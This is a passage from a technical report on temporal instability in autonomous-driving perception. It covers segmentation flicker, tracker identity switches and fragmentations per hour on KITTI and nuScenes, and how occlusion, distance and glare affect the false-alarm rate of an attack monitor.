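The measurement creates some of this apparent instability. Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation*, calculated a flow-based score for human labels instead of a model's output, using a driving video from MIT DriveSeg in which every frame is labelled. The labels should have scored close to 1 but scored 0.87, so a perfect model would appear to flicker on this video. When the estimated flow connects a pixel on a car to a pixel on the road behind it, the pair counts as a disagreement even though both labels are right. Small differences in how annotators drew the outlines may also have lowered the score.

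As with box jitter, narrow objects are affected most. If the flow is wrong by one pixel sideways, the overlap for a pole 4 pixels wide drops to 3/5, or 0.60.

Zhang, Borse and colleagues propose matching pixels by visual similarity instead of flow, which raised the score for the human labels to 0.98. But their method can match a pixel to any similar-looking pixel in the next frame, so it may miss a label change if something similar nearby still has the old label.

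Varghese and colleagues (2020) found that switching between four flow methods moved a network's score by 2 to 7 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 9 to 16 on CamVid. The best and worst networks on Cityscapes were only about 12 points apart, so the choice of flow method can matter as much as the choice of network. These results only weakly support their conclusion that the score is fairly independent of the flow method. Procedures also differ between papers. *MCDS-VSS* (2024), for example, uses the flow network FlowNet2 and 100 Cityscapes validation clips. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same software produced them on the same video. A team with some fully labelled video should score the human labels first to see how much of the inconsistency comes from the measurement.

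### Where labels change

Label changes are concentrated at the edges of objects. Pfeuffer and Dietmayer list flickering edges as a typical error of single-frame segmentation, along with "ghost" objects that appear for one frame. Varghese, Roß and colleagues illustrate instability with a motorcycle and several bicycles, whose thin frames and wheels are mostly edge.

Distance makes this worse, because a larger share of a small object's pixels lies close to its outline. Suppose labels are unreliable within 2 pixels of any outline. A pedestrian who fills 40 by 100 pixels at 10 metres has 14% of their pixels in that band. At 40 metres, the same pedestrian fills 10 by 25 pixels, and the share is 50%.

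*WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for generated driving videos, trims the border from each labelled region before counting label changes. Trimming removes much of the noise from both the segmentation model and the optical flow, but it would also remove most of a pole or a distant pedestrian. The benchmark separately measures how consistently each connected region persists across frames.

### A drone study

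The highest recent figures come from drone footage rather than road driving. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, August 2026) compared the labels at the same pixel positions in 20 frames sampled from a drone flight. Between one sampled frame and the next, 15.7% of pixels changed label with SegEarth-OV, 25.4% with SegFormer, and 29.5% when SAM outlined the objects and a simple rule assigned classes by area.

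Jamwal then used depth and camera position to correct for the drone's movement. Across five scenes, this lowered SegEarth-OV's average only from 30.3% to 26.2%, so camera movement explained about an eighth of the changes. The rest would include real label flicker, but also changes caused by moving objects and by any errors in the depth or position data.

These percentages should not be applied to cars. The frames were sampled from a drone flight, so the view could change much more between them than between neighbouring frames from a car's camera. The drone's view from above is also mostly of static roofs, roads and trees, while a car's camera records nearby objects sweeping past and other vehicles moving. In three of the five scenes, only about 5% of the image had usable depth, so the corrected figure is based on a small part of those scenes.

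Jamwal's finding that poor matching can make a model look more stable does matter for cars. Jamwal divided the scene into 20-centimetre cubes and measured how well the labels in each cube agreed over time. About 58% of the cubes appeared in only one frame, so they automatically had perfect agreement. Adding 0.3% noise to the depth data raised average agreement from 0.957 to 0.978 because fewer cubes appeared in more than one frame. The masking step has a similar weakness, since a strict mask can discard the pixels that are hardest to label. Anyone who reports a flicker percentage should also report how many pixels the mask kept.

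### From changed pixels to alarms

The percentage of changed pixels does not measure how the changes are arranged. In a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel Cityscapes image, 1% is about 21,000 pixels. These could form thin lines around every object, which a monitor should ignore, or a single patch the size of a nearby car.

A monitor can separate these cases by grouping changed pixels that touch each other and raising an alarm only when a group reaches a minimum size. In a hypothetical example, a camera records 10 frames a second in clean driving, and each pair of frames contains these changes on average, after motion correction and masking:

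| Cause | Size of each region (pixels) | Regions per pair of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of object outlines | 15 | 1,200 |
| Poles and signs | 100 | 40 |
| Distant vehicle changes class | 600 | 0.5 |
| Part of a bicycle becomes motorcycle | 3,000 | 0.05 |
| Stretch of pavement becomes road | 15,000 | 0.01 |

Together these regions average 22,600 pixels, or 1.1% of the image. The number of regions that could raise an alarm depends almost entirely on the minimum size. Raising the minimum also reduces the greatest distance at which a pedestrian who vanishes from the labels would still form a large enough region, shown in the last column below. The calculation treats the pedestrian as a rectangle 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide and assumes a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

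| Minimum region (pixels) | Regions per hour | Vanished pedestrian still counts up to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,460,160 | 261 m |
| 500 | 20,160 | 82 m |
| 1,000 | 2,160 | 58 m |
| 10,000 | 360 | 18 m |
| 20,000 | 0 | 13 m |

With a minimum region size of 50 pixels, the alarm would be on almost constantly. Raising the minimum from 500 to 1,000 pixels removes 89% of the regions, because it excludes the distant vehicles. At 10,000 pixels, the monitor would miss an attack that erases a pedestrian more than 18 metres away, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.3 seconds. Setting the minimum in square metres instead would include distant pedestrians, but it would also include the distant vehicles again.

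The pixel percentage and the alarm count can also change independently. If a better model halved the number of outline fragments, the share of changed pixels would fall from 1.1% to 0.6%, but the counts in the table would stay the same. To estimate alarms, a team therefore needs to measure the sizes of the changed regions and track them over time. A patch of pavement that is labeled as road for one frame and then as pavement again appears in the table as two regions, although it is one incident.

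## Counting identity switches and broken tracks on KITTI and nuScenes

Tracking benchmarks count individual errors over a known amount of driving, so their results convert into hourly rates more easily than stability scores do. Two of these errors matter to attack monitors. An identity switch happens when a tracker changes the identity it has assigned to an object. A fragmentation happens when a track is interrupted and later resumes. Published trackers make roughly 220 to 1,080 switches per hour of driving on nuScenes, but a monitor would miss some of them and detect many other events that the benchmarks don't count as switches.

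### How benchmarks count switches and fragmentations

In each frame, a scoring program pairs the tracker's boxes with nearby labelled objects. *Objects as Spatio-Temporal 2.5D points* (2022), for example, accepts a pair when the two centres are within 2 metres of each other on the ground. The program then follows each labelled object through the video and counts an identity switch when the identity number of its matched track changes. The scoring library py-motmetrics counts a fragmentation when an object goes from tracked to not tracked, according to its documentation as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms.

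In a hypothetical example, four cars stay in view for five frames. The table gives the identity number the tracker assigns to each car, with a dash where the car has no box.

| Car | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Switches | Fragmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | – | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

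Car A flickers but keeps its identity, which counts as one fragmentation. Car B's track is interrupted and resumes with a new identity, which counts as both a switch and a fragmentation. Cars C and D swap identities, which counts as two switches although the tracker made one mistake. These three events add up to three switches and two fragmentations.

In February 2021, KITTI began counting identity changes that occur after a gap, according to cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*, the benchmark's official results page. Under the earlier rule, car B would have had a fragmentation but no switch.

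### Why overall scores hide switches

The traditional overall score is multi-object tracking accuracy, or MOTA:

MOTA = 1 − (false positives + misses + identity switches) / labelled boxes

Each term is a total over all frames. The example above has 20 labelled boxes, two misses, three switches and no false positives, so its MOTA is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

Switches have a large effect in this example but almost none in real results, because misses and false positives are far more common. *IMM-MOT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Poly-MOT, a LiDAR tracker, had 17,593 misses, 13,051 false positives and 232 switches on the nuScenes validation set. Switches are less than 1% of these errors. Tripling them would lower a MOTA calculated from these totals only from 69.7% to 69.2%.

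Trackers with nearly the same MOTA can differ widely in identity switches. In cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation 2012*, an older KITTI results page that still lists switches, PNAS-MOT has a MOTA of 90.4% for cars and KFDL has 90.3%, but PNAS-MOT made 552 switches and KFDL made 25.

The main nuScenes score, AMOTA, has the same weakness, since it averages a version of MOTA over many confidence thresholds and then over seven classes. When Liu and colleagues added their three improvements to Poly-MOT, AMOTA rose from 73.1% to 73.8%, but switches also rose, from 232 to 326. Wei, Liang and Meyer (2025), in *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models*, compare 14 combinations of tracker and detector on the nuScenes test set. The combination with the lowest AMOTA, which uses a statistical tracker called BP, has the fewest switches and the fewest fragmentations.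 This may be partly because a tracker can't switch the identity of an object it never finds.

AMOTA falls when tracking gets much worse, but not in proportion. *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSC-Track, a tracker that recognises objects partly by the positions of their neighbours. Removing the component that compares these positions more than tripled identity switches, from 298 to 950, but lowered AMOTA only from 73.2% to 70.5%.

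KITTI now ranks trackers by HOTA, which combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps each object's boxes in one track. HOTA gives much more weight to identity than MOTA does, but it does not depend on the order of the frames. Suppose a tracker finds a car perfectly in six frames and labels it 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Each identity covers half of the car's frames, so the association score is 0.5 and HOTA is √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. The sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 gets the same score, although it contains five switches instead of one.

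Anyone estimating false alarms therefore needs the raw counts.

### Switches per hour on nuScenes

The nuScenes validation and test sets each contain 150 scenes of 20 seconds, or 50 minutes of driving, so multiplying a count by 1.2 gives an hourly rate. The table combines counts from Liu et al. (2025), Wei et al. (2025) and Zhang et al. (2025). A dash means they reported no figure.

| Tracker | Switches per hour, validation | Switches per hour, test | Fragmentations per hour, test |
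|---|---|---|---|
| BP | – | 220 | 290 |
| PolarMOT (offline) | 260 | 290 | – |
| Poly-MOT | 280 | – | – |
| DSC-Track | 360 | 360 | – |
| Immortal Tracker | – | 380 | 570 |
| 3DMOTFormer | 410 | 530 | 630 |
| SimpleTrack | 490 | 690 | 710 |
| CenterPoint | 670 | 910 | – |
| FocalFormer3D | – | 1,070 | 970 |
| EagerMOT | 1,080 | – | – |

Poly-MOT makes an identity switch every 13 seconds on average, and EagerMOT makes one every 3.3 seconds, counting all the objects around the vehicle.

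Most of the trackers in the table use the same detector, CenterPoint, so how they link boxes accounts for much of the difference between them. A stronger detector does not guarantee fewer switches. FocalFormer3D, which uses a newer detector and simple tracking, has a higher AMOTA than BP but almost five times as many switches. When Wei and colleagues combined FocalFormer3D's detector with their own tracker, switches fell from 1,070 to 420 an hour and fragmentations from 970 to 330.

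Fifty minutes is also a small sample. DSC-Track's switch count barely changed between the validation and test sets, but CenterPoint made 35% more switches on the test set and SimpleTrack made 42% more. A team that measures its tracker on one of these sets should expect its result to differ by at least this much on other roads.

Camera-only systems do worse. The benchmark aggregator Wizwand's *Multi-Object Tracking on nuScenes v1.0-trainval (val)* lists UniAD, SparseDrive and MomAD, three models that go directly from camera images to a driving plan. They made 853 to 906 switches on the validation set, or about 1,020 to 1,090 an hour. These totals are similar to EagerMOT's, but the three models found only 47% to 51% of the labelled objects, so they made the switches on relatively few objects. These figures are best treated as approximate because an aggregator is a weaker source than the original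 papers.

### Switches and fragmentations per hour on KITTI

KITTI's results come from 29 test sequences. *Near-Online Multi-target Tracking with Aggregated Local Flow Descriptor* (2015) reports about 19,000 frames in the whole tracking set, recorded at 10 frames a second, and *CaTDet* (2018) lists 8,008 of them as training frames. The remaining 11,000 or so test frames cover about 18 minutes of driving, so each counted event adds about 3.3 events per hour to the measured rate.

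The ranking on the current KITTI page has no column for identity switches. The older page has one, and it still includes trackers published as recently as 2026. The table converts the older page's counts for four well-known trackers.

| Tracker | Car switches per hour | Car fragmentations per hour | Pedestrian switches per hour | Pedestrian fragmentations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterTrack | 380 | 1,090 | 310 | 2,460 |
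| EagerMOT | 400 | 1,550 | 770 | 4,510 |
| PermaTrack | 450 | 1,130 | 410 | 2,590 |
| OC-SORT | 740 | 1,540 | 530 | 2,660 |

The best recent trackers do much better on cars. RobMOT, which uses LiDAR and processes each frame as it arrives, made 25 switches and 71 fragmentations, or about 80 and 230 an hour. Fragmentation remains common for pedestrians. PermaTrack's total for cars and pedestrians is about 3,700 an hour, or roughly one a second.

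The switch counts on the older page are probably too low by today's definition, because they appear to follow the rule from before 2021, which ignored identity changes after a gap. SORT, a simple tracker from 2016, has one switch and 557 fragmentations for cars, but it is unlikely to have recovered the correct identity after almost every interruption. PermaTrack's MOTA for cars is also lower on the current page, at 91.3% instead of 91.9%. If extra switches explain the whole drop, the new rule added about 60 for every 10,000 labelled cars.

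KITTI's fragmentation counts are more useful for estimating alarms because they include interruptions whether or not the identity changed, but they are not quite comparable with those from nuScenes. Every tracker on the older KITTI page has at least as many fragmentations as switches, as expected if KITTI also counts a direct change of identity as a fragmentation. On nuScenes, several trackers have more switches than fragmentations.

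### What makes the hourly figures too high or too low

nuScenes labels two frames a second, so a tracker can lose and recover a car's identity between labels without the benchmark recording a switch. The half-second interval can also cause switches. A car moving at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres between labelled frames, compared with 1.4 metres at 10 frames a second, so a tracker that runs only on the labelled frames has a harder matching problem than one in a vehicle.

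Results on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has ten labelled frames a second, suggest that the nuScenes figures understate how often identities change at a vehicle's normal frame rate. Zhang and colleagues report that DSC-Track's switches on Waymo amount to 0.11% of labelled boxes for vehicles and 0.27% for pedestrians. An object in view for an hour would appear in 36,000 frames, so a vehicle would have about 40 switches and a pedestrian about 97. On nuScenes, the same tracker makes about 21 switches per object per hour. CenterPoint's hourly rate is also higher on Waymo, at about 94 for a vehicle and 410 for a pedestrian, compared with 40 per object on nuScenes. The datasets differ in other ways too, including how precisely a box must fit to count.

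A tracker's switch count depends on the confidence threshold that decides which boxes it keeps. For each class, the nuScenes evaluation code tries many thresholds and reports switches at the one with the highest MOTA. Switches hardly affect MOTA, so in practice this threshold gives the best balance between misses and false positives. At that setting, Poly-MOT misses 17% of the labelled boxes. Designers who worry more about missing a pedestrian would use a lower threshold, keep more doubtful boxes and probably get a different number of switches. The published count can't be adjusted for this, so they have to rerun the tracker at their own vehicle's threshold.

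Caesar and colleagues describe the nuScenes vehicle as having six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR that together cover all directions. Its switch counts therefore include switches on cars behind the vehicle and pedestrians on both pavements. If objects were spread evenly, a monitor covering only the 90 degrees ahead would be exposed to a quarter of Poly-MOT's switches, or about 70 an hour. KITTI labels only objects in view of its forward-facing camera, so its figures don't need this reduction for a front-camera monitor.

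nuScenes scores the tracking of bicycles, buses, cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, trailers and trucks. KITTI scores only cars and pedestrians, and it ignores vans, the most heavily hidden objects and anything less than 25 pixels tall. At KITTI's typical focal length of about 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall falls below the height limit at 49 metres. A monitor in a vehicle has no labels marking which objects to ignore, so its tracker will produce extra interruptions for vans, cyclists and distant pedestrians unless its designers exclude them.

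An offline tracker processes a whole recording and can use later frames to repair a gap, which a vehicle can't do while driving. On KITTI, the standard entry for the tracker MCTrack made 28 switches and 53 fragmentations for cars, while MCTrack_online made 50 and 373. Access to future frames apparently removed 86% of the fragmentations. In the nuScenes table, PolarMOT's low rate also comes from an offline version. Waymo's main ranking avoids this problem by allowing earlier frames but no future ones.

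Some of these effects raise the count and others lower it, and we can't reliably combine them into a single correction. For a monitor that covers all directions and uses a good tracker, a few hundred switches an hour in busy traffic is a reasonable starting estimate, but it could be several times too high or too low.

### What a monitor can see of a switch

A benchmark can identify a switch because it has labels for each object's true identity. Without these labels, a monitor in a vehicle on the road has only the tracker's output. A switch can appear there as one track ending and another starting nearby, as a track suddenly jumping or changing size, or as nothing unusual.

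| What happens | What the tracker reports | Visible to a monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| A car disappears briefly and returns with a new identity | One track ends, another starts nearby | Yes |
| A car gets a new identity with no gap | One number replaces another at the same place | Only if the monitor uses identities |
| Two similar cars close together swap identities | Both tracks continue with small shifts | Usually not |
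| A car and a pedestrian swap identities | Both tracks change size, and perhaps class | Yes |
| A pedestrian keeps one identity through a gap | A track pauses and resumes | Yes, if the gap is long enough |
| The detector reports an object that isn't there | A track starts and later ends | Yes, but it is not a switch |

Most switches probably belong in the first row, because most happen when a track ends too early. If the 91% to 95% shares that Pang and colleagues found applied to Poly-MOT, about 250 to 265 of its 280 switches an hour would involve one track ending and a new one beginning. Each could cause two alarms, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian behind a van, so these switches could cause at most around 500 to 530 alarms an hour.

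The persistence check in that example would have fired whether the pedestrian returned with the old identity, returned with a new one or never came back. The benchmark would count these outcomes as a fragmentation, a switch and possibly no error, respectively, but the monitor has to run the check before the outcome is known.

Swaps between similar objects are the hardest to see. Suppose two cars overlap in a camera image, with boxes 100 pixels wide and centres 30 pixels apart. If the tracker swaps their identities, each track moves 30 pixels sideways. The old and new boxes still overlap by 70/130, or 0.54, well above the minimum of 0.2 that ByteTrack accepts for a match. No track starts or ends, both objects are still cars, and the movement looks like jitter. The benchmark counts two switches, but nothing in the tracks would trigger an alarm from the monitor.

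The same swap can be easy to detect with a monitor that uses three-dimensional boxes. If the cars are in neighbouring lanes 3.5 metres apart, both tracks jump that distance sideways in a tenth of a second. This would require a speed of 126 km/h, so a simple limit on sideways speed would catch it. However, a good tracker also rejects matches that require impossible movements, so the remaining swaps tend to involve small jumps. A monitor will detect few of them unless its limits are stricter than the tracker's.

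A swap that goes unnoticed can still cause an alarm later. A monitor that predicts a car's movement from its track history will use the other car's history after the swap. This makes no difference while both cars drive straight at the same speed. But if one was braking before the swap, the predictions for both may be wrong for the next few frames.

Some monitors never use identity numbers, so identity changes do not affect them. For example, a check that compares detected boxes with a predicted map of occupied space would give the same result if the tracker renumbered every object in the scene. Missing and misplaced boxes matter for such a monitor, but the switch count is nearly irrelevant.

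### Symptoms that no switch count includes

Fragmentations without a change of identity can also cause alarms. Adding fragmentations to switches would count some incidents twice, as with car B in the example. Immortal Tracker has 380 switches and 570 fragmentations an hour on the nuScenes test set, so the number of separate incidents is between 570 an hour, if every switch happened during a fragmentation, and 950, if none did.

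False detections may be a much larger source of false alarms than identity switches. At the threshold used for counting, Poly-MOT reported 13,051 boxes on the validation set that matched no labelled object, or about 15,700 an hour. Some of these were probably real objects with badly placed boxes. If the average false track lasted two seconds, it would contain four of these boxes, so there would be about 3,900 false tracks an hour, 14 times Poly-MOT's switch rate. Even if each lasted 20 seconds, false tracks would still outnumber switches. Each false track appears suddenly and then vanishes, as an injected ghost car does.

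Scoring can also record a fragmentation when the tracker's output is unbroken. If jitter moves a box's centre 2.1 metres from the true centre for one frame, a benchmark with a 2-metre limit counts the object as missed in that frame, even though the track continues with the same identity. A persistence check would not raise an alarm, but a position check might flag the jump.

Counts of switches and fragmentations therefore can't be used as counts of alarms. It is better to run the tracker and monitor together on recorded clean driving and count how often tracks end in view, start in view or jump. This needs no labels, so a team can use many hours of its own recordings instead of 50 minutes of nuScenes. Labels on a smaller sample can then show which events were real switches, which were false detections and which were people or cars that had gone out of sight.

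## Finding the causes: occlusion, distance, glare and ambiguous objects

A count of faults from recorded driving applies only to roads, traffic and weather like those in the recording. To predict the fault rate on another route, a team needs to know how often perception fails in each condition and how much of the route has that condition. Published results give useful figures for distance and rougher ones for occlusion. For lighting, they mostly give accuracy scores rather than flicker rates.

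### Splitting faults by condition

The labels in KITTI and nuScenes cover most of the likely causes.

| Property | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fully visible, partly hidden, largely hidden or unknown | 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100% visible |
| Size in the image | Height limits of 40 and 25 pixels | Calculated from the box |
| Distance | Calculated from the 3D box | Calculated from the 3D box |
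| LiDAR points on the object | Counted inside the 3D box | Listed for each box |
| Light and weather | Daylight only | Scene descriptions mention night and rain |

*AmodalBox* (2026) compares detectors using the four nuScenes bins, which describe how visible an object is in the camera images. A LiDAR on the roof may have a clearer view of the same object. KITTI's easy level requires objects to be at least 40 pixels tall, and its moderate and hard levels require at least 25. In images from KITTI's camera, a person 1.7 metres tall drops below 40 pixels at about 31 metres.

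If a dataset has no occlusion labels, a team can estimate occlusion from the bounding boxes. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) draws the boxes onto a blank image from farthest to nearest, so that nearer boxes cover more distant ones, and takes the covered share of each box as its occlusion. This method misses occlusion by anything without a box, so a pedestrian behind a hedge would count as fully visible.

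The next step is to divide the faults in each condition by the time objects spent in it:

fault rate = faults in the condition / object-hours in the condition

One object-hour is one object in view for an hour, or 60 objects in view for a minute each. Suppose a recording contains 60 detection gaps for fully visible objects and 40 for half-hidden ones. If the visible objects add up to 2 object-hours and the half-hidden ones to 0.2, the rates are 30 and 200 gaps per object-hour. The half-hidden objects have fewer gaps in total, but their rate is almost seven times as high.

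Published counts of identity switches often omit the number of labelled objects, which is needed to calculate a rate. In *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions*, Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues (2026) tested trackers on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks. The tracker MCTrack made 1,804 identity switches on objects within 50 metres and 836 on those at 100 to 150 metres. The paper does not give the number of labelled objects in each band, so the rate of switches may still be higher for distant objects.

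Conditions also overlap, so the tagged condition may not be the cause of the errors. In the same tests, MCTrack's overall tracking score (AMOTA) was 33.0% in illuminated scenes and 13.2% in scenes with glare. MCTrack was following boxes from CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, so camera glare cannot explain the drop. Direct sunlight can add noise to LiDAR, but the glare scenes may also have had faster, more distant or more heavily hidden traffic. A more reliable test would compare objects at similar distances and visibility, with and without glare.

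### Occlusion

Visibility and distance each have a large effect on detection. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) tests a detection pipeline on about 122,000 labelled nuScenes objects and counts an object as covered if the pipeline places a box within 4 metres of it. Coverage was 96% for nearby, fully visible objects and 33% for those in the most distant and most hidden group. It fell with distance at every visibility level and with occlusion at every distance.

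These shares do not convert directly into flicker. If a detector finds an object in a share p of frames, and the result in each frame is independent of the last, it will switch between finding and missing the object in a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs of neighbouring frames.

| Share of frames in which the detector finds the object | Pairs with a flicker |
|---|---|
| 96% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 33% | 44% |
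| 5% | 10% |

Flicker is most common when the detector finds an object about half the time, and rare when it finds the object almost always or almost never. Real frames are not independent, so actual flicker rates are probably lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. A coverage of 33% could mean that the pipeline always found a third of the objects and never found the rest, which would produce no flicker.

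A long partial occlusion can cause more faults than a complete one. A pedestrian who passes behind a van usually causes one gap in detection, but detection of a car that stays half hidden behind a lorry for a minute can flicker throughout, because the car's score may stay close to the confidence threshold.

A detector can also output only one box for two visible objects, because it deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes when their overlap exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.4. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes of equal height, each 40 pixels wide, with centres x pixels apart. Their overlap is (40 − x)/(40 + x), which exceeds 0.4 when x is less than about 17 pixels. As they walk past each other, the detector deletes one person's box while more than 40% of that person is still visible, so the monitor receives one box even though both people were detected.

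When an object has been completely hidden, the tracker has to recognise it when it returns. The BDD100K counts showed that such returns are routine in city traffic. A team should count them separately from flicker, because the number of returns depends on the street layout and traffic, while flicker depends more on the detector.

The benchmarks give less information about false boxes caused by occlusion, such as two boxes on the visible ends of one partly hidden bus. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that recall, the share of real objects found, falls as visibility drops. It does not break down precision, the share of boxes that are correct, by visibility, because a box that matches no labelled object has no visibility label.

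The figures for each visibility bin are also specific to one trained model. In *AmodalBox*, generating the training labels differently raised accuracy in all four nuScenes bins.

### Distance and LiDAR points

Wang and colleagues used their Stability Index to score CenterPoint's consistency between frames on Waymo. The score fell as objects got farther away. It rose with the number of LiDAR points on the object, but levelled off at about 125 points.

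The number of points falls roughly with the square of distance, because the laser beams spread out both sideways and vertically:

points at distance d = points at 10 m × (10/d)²

A car with 2,000 points at 10 metres has 125 points at 40 metres. Hiding half of the car removes about half of its points, so it reaches 125 points at 28 metres instead. A pedestrian with 300 points at 10 metres drops below 125 at 15 metres. Point count therefore combines distance, size and occlusion, and may predict LiDAR flicker better than distance alone.

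Wang and colleagues found, however, that detections of small vehicles were generally more stable than those of large ones. They suggest that detections of long vehicles such as lorries, buses and trams are less stable because these vehicles are rarer in the training data and harder for the network to capture as a whole. A motorway route with many lorries could therefore produce more jitter than one with the same amount of traffic but fewer lorries.

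Accuracy also falls with distance, but by very different amounts in two studies. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on American highway driving, and *A2RL Vmax* (Klemp, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) used LiDAR recordings of driverless racing cars in Abu Dhabi.

| Detector and dataset | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, camera, 2D boxes (TruckDrive) | 63.9 | 54.6 | 43.2 |
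| Far3D, camera, 3D boxes (TruckDrive) | 35.5 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| BEVFusion, camera and LiDAR, 3D boxes (TruckDrive) | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| CenterPoint, LiDAR, 3D boxes (A2RL) | 76.9 | 62.0 | 32.9 |

The scores are average precision out of 100. The distance bands for TruckDrive are 0–50, 50–150 and 150–250 metres, and those for A2RL are 0–80, 80–130 and over 130 metres. The camera detector DINO still found many vehicles beyond 150 metres, while Far3D, which must locate them in 3D from camera images, found almost none. Distance may therefore affect a monitor that reads 2D boxes differently from one that reads 3D boxes. These tests score each frame separately, so they do not measure flicker.

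Klemp and colleagues also measured tracking, using sequences rather than separate frames. They gave the tracker AB3DMOT perfect boxes taken from the labels, so every error came from the tracker. They published error totals for objects within 80, 130 and 300 metres. Subtracting each total from the next gives approximate error counts for each distance band, and dividing each count by the number of labelled boxes in that band gives its error rate.

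| Distance | Share of labelled boxes | Switches | Fragmentations | Switches per box (nearest band = 1) | Fragmentations per box (nearest band = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 m | 53.5% | 32 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
| 80–130 m | 24.9% | 29 | 96 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 130–300 m | 21.6% | 22 | 114 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Beyond 80 metres, switches were almost twice as common per box, and fragmentations were two and a half to three and a half times as common. The switch counts are small, and the box shares describe the whole dataset rather than only the test recordings. The cars exceeded 200 km/h, so the ratios may not hold on public roads. Real detectors would also miss boxes, more often at greater distances.

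Klemp and colleagues attribute many of these errors to cornering. If the vehicle turns by 2 degrees between frames, an object 20 metres away appears to move 0.7 metres sideways, while one 150 metres away appears to move 5.2 metres. Unless the tracker corrects precisely for this rotation, the distant object appears far from its predicted position. A winding road could therefore cause more switches than a straight one with the same traffic.

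*Far3Det* (2022) reports that 15.6% of labelled objects in nuScenes have no LiDAR points, and about a third of these are not hidden by anything. The benchmark leaves out all objects without LiDAR points by default, so its published error counts do not include them.

False positives are a problem even at moderate distances. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion*, CenterPoint's average precision was 40.1 at 10–20 metres and 26.7 at 20–30 metres. Adding camera information raised these scores to 61.5 and 39.3 by removing false positives.

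### Glare and changing light

Sun glare is difficult for detectors that have not been trained on it. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*, collected 2,157 dashcam images of American traffic signs in strong sun glare. Seven detectors trained on an older sign dataset without such glare had an average precision of 34.7 on these images. Adding glare images to the training data raised the average to 67.9. The gain varied widely between detectors. TOOD improved from 57.4 to 73.6, and YOLOX improved from 17.0 to 60.7.

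This 33-point difference does not measure the effect of glare itself, because Gray and colleagues did not test the same detectors on glare-free images from the same cameras. The added training images came from the same cameras and area as the test images, which would help the detectors even without glare. Although the images come from video, the detectors processed them as stills, so the scores do not show how often the detection of a sign flickers.

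The collection process gives a rough idea of how common glare is. About 35% of the original videos contained some sun glare, but only 18 minutes of the 40 hours recorded around Orlando went into the dataset, as clips with both glare and a sign. Glare must therefore have affected at least 0.75% of the driving time, and probably more, because signs are often out of view.

The video benchmark in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) suggests thresholds for tagging glare. Detection accuracy fell by 35% when the sun saturated more than a quarter of a sign's area. Lens flare that covered more than a tenth of the target made misclassification four times as likely. The benchmark adds disturbances to real driving clips, so these thresholds need checking against natural glare. The clips last 15 seconds in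 this version but one second in the journal version (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026), which is too short to show how long a natural fault lasts.

Esfahani (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, notes that lamps at night and reflective surfaces cause glare as well as the sun, and that glare looks different depending on a camera's shutter speed and exposure. The sun's position alone is therefore not enough to identify it. Esfahani released a dataset for training software to find glare in images, which could help a team tag glare in its own recordings.

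Tunnel exits cause a related problem because the camera has to adapt quickly to daylight. If the image stays too bright for half a second, a camera running at 10 frames a second could lose every object ahead for five frames, which is longer than the three-frame wait in the persistence check described earlier. The number of faults would depend on how many tunnels the route has, so a team should measure faults per exit rather than per hour.

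LED lights that look steady to people can appear dark in a camera image because many LEDs switch on and off rapidly. For example, a traffic light might pulse 100 times a second and be lit for 3 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle. In bright sun, the camera might use a 1-millisecond exposure, which would miss the light completely in 60% of frames. An exposure of 7 milliseconds or more would always catch some light.

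The dark frames can also come in long runs. If the camera takes exactly 10 frames a second and the light pulses 100.1 times a second, each frame falls one hundredth of a cycle later than the last. The light would look dark for 6 seconds and then lit for 4. A monitor that checks for implausible traffic light changes could raise an alarm each time.

Darkness affects cameras much more than LiDAR, which supplies its own light. All three trackers that Xu and colleagues tested on LiDAR detections scored 49% to 60% AMOTA in the dark, higher than they did in illuminated, twilight or glare scenes. The dark scenes may have been easier in other ways, but this is a good reason not to apply a camera system's night-time fault rate to a LiDAR system.

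### Why the same detector scores 58% and 33%

CenterPoint has a mean average precision of 58% on nuScenes but only 33% on TruckScenes. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that environmental conditions are harder in TruckScenes, which includes fog, snow and heavy glare. But the two datasets also differ in several ways besides weather.

| | nuScenes | TruckScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Car | Truck |
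| LiDAR sensors | 1 | 6 |
| Labelled frames | About 40,000 | About 30,000 |
| Maximum distance for scoring cars | 50 m | 150 m |
| Roads | City streets | Motorways, cities, rural roads and freight terminals |

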